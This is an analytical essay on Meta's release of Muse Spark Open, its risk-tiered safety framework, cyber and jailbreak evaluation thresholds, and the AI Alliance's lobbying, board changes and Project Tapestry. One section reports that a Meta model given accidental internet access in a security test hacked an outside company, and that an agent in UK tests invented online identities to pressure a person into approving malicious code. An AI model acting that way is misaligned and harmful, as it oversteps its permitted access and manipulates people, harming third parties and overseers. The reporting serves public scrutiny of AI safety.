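In May 2026 Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". Five months later Meta published the weights of a newer version. If Meta withheld the weights in May because it considered the model dangerous, either the extra safety training removed the danger or Meta changed its mind about it. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed at first.

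Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which appears to succeed the April policy. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the April policy came out on the same day as the first Muse Spark, along with a safety report on that model. Some details may have changed since then, but the earlier policy shows how Meta approaches the decision to release a model. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and sorts models into three levels by what they could do before Meta adds safeguards.

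| Level | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any listed route to catastrophe | Release it |
| High | Its release could contribute substantially | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Further development alone could contribute substantially, or release could uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |

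Meta considers only "net new" harm, meaning harm that people could not already cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A model that only matches a rival's open model can still reach the high risk level, because Meta's baseline excludes both models.

In the cybersecurity tests, the model first tries simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the release until it has done harder tests. If the attempts were independent and every puzzle equally difficult, a model with a chance *p* of success per attempt would solve

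*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

of them. That reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%, so even a rather unreliable hacker triggers the harder tests. To keep its high rating, the model must then do something much more demanding, such as breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or exploiting a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta tests models more rigorously if it might publish the weights. It trains them further on dangerous subjects to see how capable an attacker could make them, and it tests whether its safeguards still work against people who can retrain the model. This is the right approach because retraining may remove the model's refusals.

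Meta's example of adequate safeguards in biology is less reassuring. It includes a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around refusals. A persistent user could therefore get dangerous answers fairly often. Meta says it may demand more where the type of release increases the risk, and it would need to do so for open weights.

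If Muse Spark Open fell below the high level only after the extra safety training, its safety depends on training that a user might undo. Meta didn't make clear in its announcement whether the model was already below that level before the training. It referred readers to the model's documentation for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

Under the April policy, either Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer, or the company's director of alignment and risk approves each release. The person in charge of building the models can therefore also decide that they are safe to publish. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. He also didn't say whether they could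 stop a release that failed their review.

### The hacking incident

Five days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Irregular, a security firm that Meta had hired to test the model's hacking abilities, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service. According to Claims Journal, The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the outside company's internal environment.

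Irregular played down the incident as the same configuration problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, with no escape from a secure environment and no sophisticated attack. Still, the model attacked a real company, which nobody had intended. That week, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in its own tests had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Those tests deliberately allowed internet access.

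Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, so the incident is not evidence that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. The harm was unintentional, which is the kind Zuckerberg expected openness to help with most, but publishing the weights would not have prevented Irregular's mistake. Ten weeks later Meta published the weights of the next version, with extra safety training. Everyone who downloads it now has to contain it themselves, and many will know less about containment than a specialist security firm.

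### How much one more model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. Marginal risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Muse Spark Open can do far more for an attacker than a web search, but it may add little to what the Chinese models that anyone could already download can do, since Meta claimed only that it was the most capable American open model.

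But comparing each model with the last can hide risks that add up. Suppose ten open models come out in turn, and each raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a certain attack by one percentage point. None looks alarming beside its predecessor, but together they raise the chance by ten points. Meta's comparison with a world without AI avoids this problem, although it doesn't account for the fact that withholding one model achieves little if another is already available.

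The benefit to defenders should also be measured against the models they can already use. A bank that already pays for the best closed model gains little from a slightly weaker open one, while a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may gain a lot. A good experiment would give attackers and defenders the best open model already available, then the new one without its safeguards, and measure how much each group improves. LeCun and Zuckerberg would expect the defenders to gain more. Their critics doubt it, especially in biology, where a better model can help an attacker immediately while a defender may still need months to produce a vaccine.

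## What Meta gave the AI Alliance and what it gained

Meta gained allies in arguing for open models when it and IBM launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. The list of partners published that day had 57 names. Nearly a third were universities, including Yale, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The list also included public bodies such as NASA, CERN and the US National Science Foundation, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and start-ups such as Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, were not on it.

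The new coalition promised to build tests and safety tools, support open models in many languages, improve the software for AI chips and train researchers. It also wanted to inform policymakers about "precision regulation", a phrase IBM had used since 2020 for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

### Two founders with different needs

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said at the launch that open development lets more people benefit from AI, build products with it and work on its safety. He added that the Alliance's shared tools would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not", so joining did not commit Meta to publishing its own models. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, credited recent progress in AI to open collaboration and wanted the open ecosystem to be based on safety, accountability and scientific rigour.

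IBM makes its money by selling software and services to businesses. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as an integrator, a company that gets models, data and computing infrastructure to work together inside a customer's business. It has its own Granite models but also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap models raise demand for this work, and IBM can do it with almost anyone's model, whereas Meta wanted developers to settle on Llama.

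Meta and IBM both needed the law to keep allowing them to release model weights. Meta had more at stake because it released much larger models than IBM did, and lawmakers were mostly worried about the largest ones.

When the founders announced the coalition, Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, told Fortune (2023) that they were still working out how to govern it. He also said IBM had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years and had built an open-source toolkit with Meta.

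### Models from Meta, staff from IBM

Meta's main contribution was Llama itself. In 2024, the AI Alliance gave six examples of what open models could do for research and industry. Meta had made two of them, Llama and the protein-folding model ESMFold. A third, SemiKong, is a model for the semiconductor industry that the start-up Aitomatic developed with other members by training Llama further. Mark Zuckerberg hoped for this kind of outside work when he made the business case for releasing Llama.

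IBM supplied models too. Granite was another of the six examples, and the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* promoted Prithvi, a family of models of the Earth that IBM built with NASA. But IBM also supplied many of the people who run the Alliance. The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata* credits Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, with leading the creation of the Alliance with Meta. Dean Wampler, the Alliance's head of technology, and Agata Ferretti, who leads its work in Europe, also come from IBM. The Alliance's published staff list identifies nobody as a Meta employee, although it gives no employer for several people.

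### The Alliance's lobbying

Before its July 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested public comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes many of the 362 replies. The Alliance wanted independent research on marginal risk and wanted rules that also considered the benefits. Meta asked for common standards for testing models and argued that the spread of American open models served the national interest. IBM stressed safety, competitiveness and transparency.

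The Alliance was therefore on the same side as its founders, but its emphasis was closest to that of researchers at Stanford and Princeton, who also wanted policy to start from marginal risk. Its reply is weak evidence of Meta's influence, because Google and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the Alliance, also praised open models in their replies.

California's bill SB 1047 is a better test because it would have put new duties on Meta. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm and applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to the bill's author that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The AI Alliance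 objected to the bill in May 2024 and later called for a veto, saying it would burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems.

Meta was the most obvious of the few Alliance members that could have spent $100 million on training one model. The bill would have hurt start-ups mainly if Meta had responded by withholding its models. That was a real possibility, but it means the Alliance was protecting small companies by defending Meta, their largest supplier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though the Alliance may have made little difference, since OpenAI had also opposed it.

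The following year the Alliance made a similar argument against New York's RAISE Act, another bill regulating the most advanced models. In a letter of 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote that a developer can't foresee or prevent every misuse of a model that others run and adapt. It called the bill "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". Critics of open weights cite the same lack of control to argue that developers should show a model is safe before releasing it.

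The letter also predicted that makers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them. Meta had already done something similar in Europe by withholding the rights to its multimodal Llama models. That made the threat credible, though Meta was also one of the few companies that could carry it out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the bill in December 2025.

Members didn't always share the Alliance's emphasis. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit on the original list, told the NTIA that all foundation models need safeguards in proportion to their risks. The Alliance signed the New York letter only in the name of its trade association, without naming the companies or universities that supported it. It would be unfair to count every member, least of all a government agency like NASA, as an opponent of the bill.

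In Europe the Alliance has worked on compliance as well as policy. Ferretti, who works at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, deals with European Union policymakers and standards bodies. Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow helped launch the Alliance's Open Trusted Data Initiative, which offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The compliance work is closer to IBM's business than to Meta's, because IBM's customers need help with it.

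### Meta's seats on the boards

Ten days after the New York letter, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits: a charity for research and education, and a trade association, which American tax law allows to lobby far more freely than a charity. Annunziata and a representative of Meta would be the founding co-chairs of both boards. The Alliance did not name Meta's representative, though it named every other company's.

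Ten months later, in April 2026, Meta had still not named anyone, and the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Meta's seat on each board as "To be announced". By 15 August the page no longer listed those seats, and by 29 November it no longer listed Annunziata either.

| Date | Charity's board | Trade association's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative to co-chair | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative to co-chair |
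| April 2026 | Annunziata listed; Meta's seat "To be announced" | Annunziata listed; Meta's seat "To be announced" |
| 15 August 2026 | Annunziata as chairman; nobody from Meta | Annunziata only |
| 29 November 2026 | Five members, none from IBM or Meta | No names |

The Alliance gave no reason for these changes on the page. Meta may have given up the seats or never filled them. On 8 April 2026, the Alliance was already calling Annunziata its chairman rather than a co-chair.

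The missing names don't prove that Meta left the Alliance. ETH Zurich and ServiceNow also lost their places on the boards between April and August, although two ServiceNow researchers took part in an Alliance workshop in May. IBM stayed involved after Annunziata's name disappeared. The AI Alliance's *Blogs* page lists an October meetup at an IBM office in New York and a November publication by IBM and two Indian organizations.

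In July 2026 the membership page of the AI Alliance's trade association listed Meta second, after IBM, in a selection of the Alliance's more than 200 member organizations. That figure covers the whole Alliance, not just the association, so Meta may not be paying the association's dues. Meta probably remained a member of the Alliance that summer without any visible part in running it.

### LeCun changes sides of the table

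Yann LeCun's position in the Alliance became more prominent after he left Meta. According to Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*, he led Meta's AI research for 12 years before founding Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). The start-up has raised more than $1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Toyota and Samsung. It works on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to language models.

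On 8 April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) announced that LeCun would be its chief science advisor. Meta launched its first closed Muse model on the same day, presumably by coincidence. By August LeCun had also joined the charity's board, but as chairman of AMI Labs, so he doesn't fill Meta's seat.

LeCun's main task is to guide Project Tapestry, through which the AI Alliance wants organizations in many countries to train an open model together. He still argues, as he did at Meta, that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI. But in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, he now also writes, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." This applies to Llama as much as to any other open-weight model, since Meta chose the data and design and outsiders could only adapt what it released.

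### How Tapestry works

Tapestry starts with a shared base model. Each participant trains a copy further on its own data, which can stay on its own computers, and sends back the changes in the weights. The organizers combine these changes into a new base model, send it out, and repeat the process.

Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training in India moves it to 0.56, and training in Australia moves it to 0.52. In the simplest scheme, the organizers take the average, 0.54, and do the same for every other weight. Wampler has proposed a more elaborate scheme in which reviewers examine each contribution before accepting it and can later undo one without discarding the rest.

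Participants can also keep their own versions. A government might train the base model on its national archives and run the result itself, without sharing the archives or the finished model. Christopher Nguyen, the head of Aitomatic and Tapestry's chief architect, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture". In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, he says participants shouldn't lose what they rely on "because somebody changed their business model or their strategy". He was speaking in Paris in May 2026, a month after Meta launched Muse as a closed model, though he named no company.

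The report lists 46 people who attended the workshop in Paris or online. Three were from IBM and none from Meta. LeCun opened the meeting by comparing AI to other infrastructure, which he thinks tends to become open over time.

In June BharatGen, an Indian project that builds models for the country's languages, agreed to anchor India's part in Tapestry. The AI Alliance said then that it had made progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. Its first results, completed on 1 September, were more mixed. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. But merging the weights half as many times, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse.

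Unequal computing power caused another problem. The Indian site had more of it than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from its partner. The cultural training changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. That is a serious weakness in a project that promises countries a model suited to their own values, and the Alliance deserves credit for publishing the result.

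Tapestry's organizers hoped to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. They plan to attempt a frontier model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if they can find the money, data and computing power. The Alliance aims to raise at least $100 million for all its work, plus 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (the work of 10,000 AI chips for a year). The donated computing would be equivalent to running a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 for about seven months. At the rate of the second quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending reaches $100 million about every seven hours. Meta could change Tapestry's prospects by joining, but it was not among the consortium's listed members at the end of November.

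### Was the Alliance a lobby for its founders?

A sceptic would point out that IBM and Meta launched the Alliance five weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, which led to the NTIA inquiry, and three days before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Alliance then opposed the two state bills that most threatened large open releases. At its launch, it counted Llama 2 among the leading open models, although the Open Source Initiative had already objected to Meta calling the model open source. Support from universities and scientific agencies made Meta's position look less like self-interest.

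The trade association warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and plans to teach members of Congress and federal agencies about open-source AI. Companies that pay for its top membership tier get a seat on the committee that steers its policy, and those in the next tier can vote for the committee. The AI Alliance says the association will also raise money for Tapestry and other non-profit work, so the companies that pay for lobbying may end up paying for much of the research too.

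But the academic and non-profit members had their own reasons to join. The National Science Foundation planned to offer the Alliance's tools to American researchers through a national programme for sharing AI resources. MLCommons, whose director sits on the charity's board, wanted help with safety tests that any developer could use. Members have also produced work that does not obviously help Meta's lobbying, such as a benchmark for models that analyse satellite images.

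Events in 2026 are stronger evidence that the Alliance was never simply a vehicle for Meta. If it had existed mainly to promote Llama, it would have had little left to do once Meta replaced Llama with a closed model. Instead, it began its most ambitious project, which aims to make countries less dependent on companies like Meta. IBM's influence looks more lasting than Meta's, because IBM employees have run much of the Alliance's daily work and IBM's business still benefits from a wide choice of models.

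Details about funding could change this assessment. The association's membership page describes its tiers but does not list their prices or which companies have paid for each one, and the Alliance has not disclosed what share of its funding came from IBM or Meta. It is also unclear who drafted its letters to lawmakers. If Meta paid for most of the policy work, it had more influence than its empty board seats suggest.

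By the summer of 2026, Meta also had other ways to make the same case. In July, it and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open models. By then Nvidia, which was not on the Alliance's original list, was backing a separate coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance.
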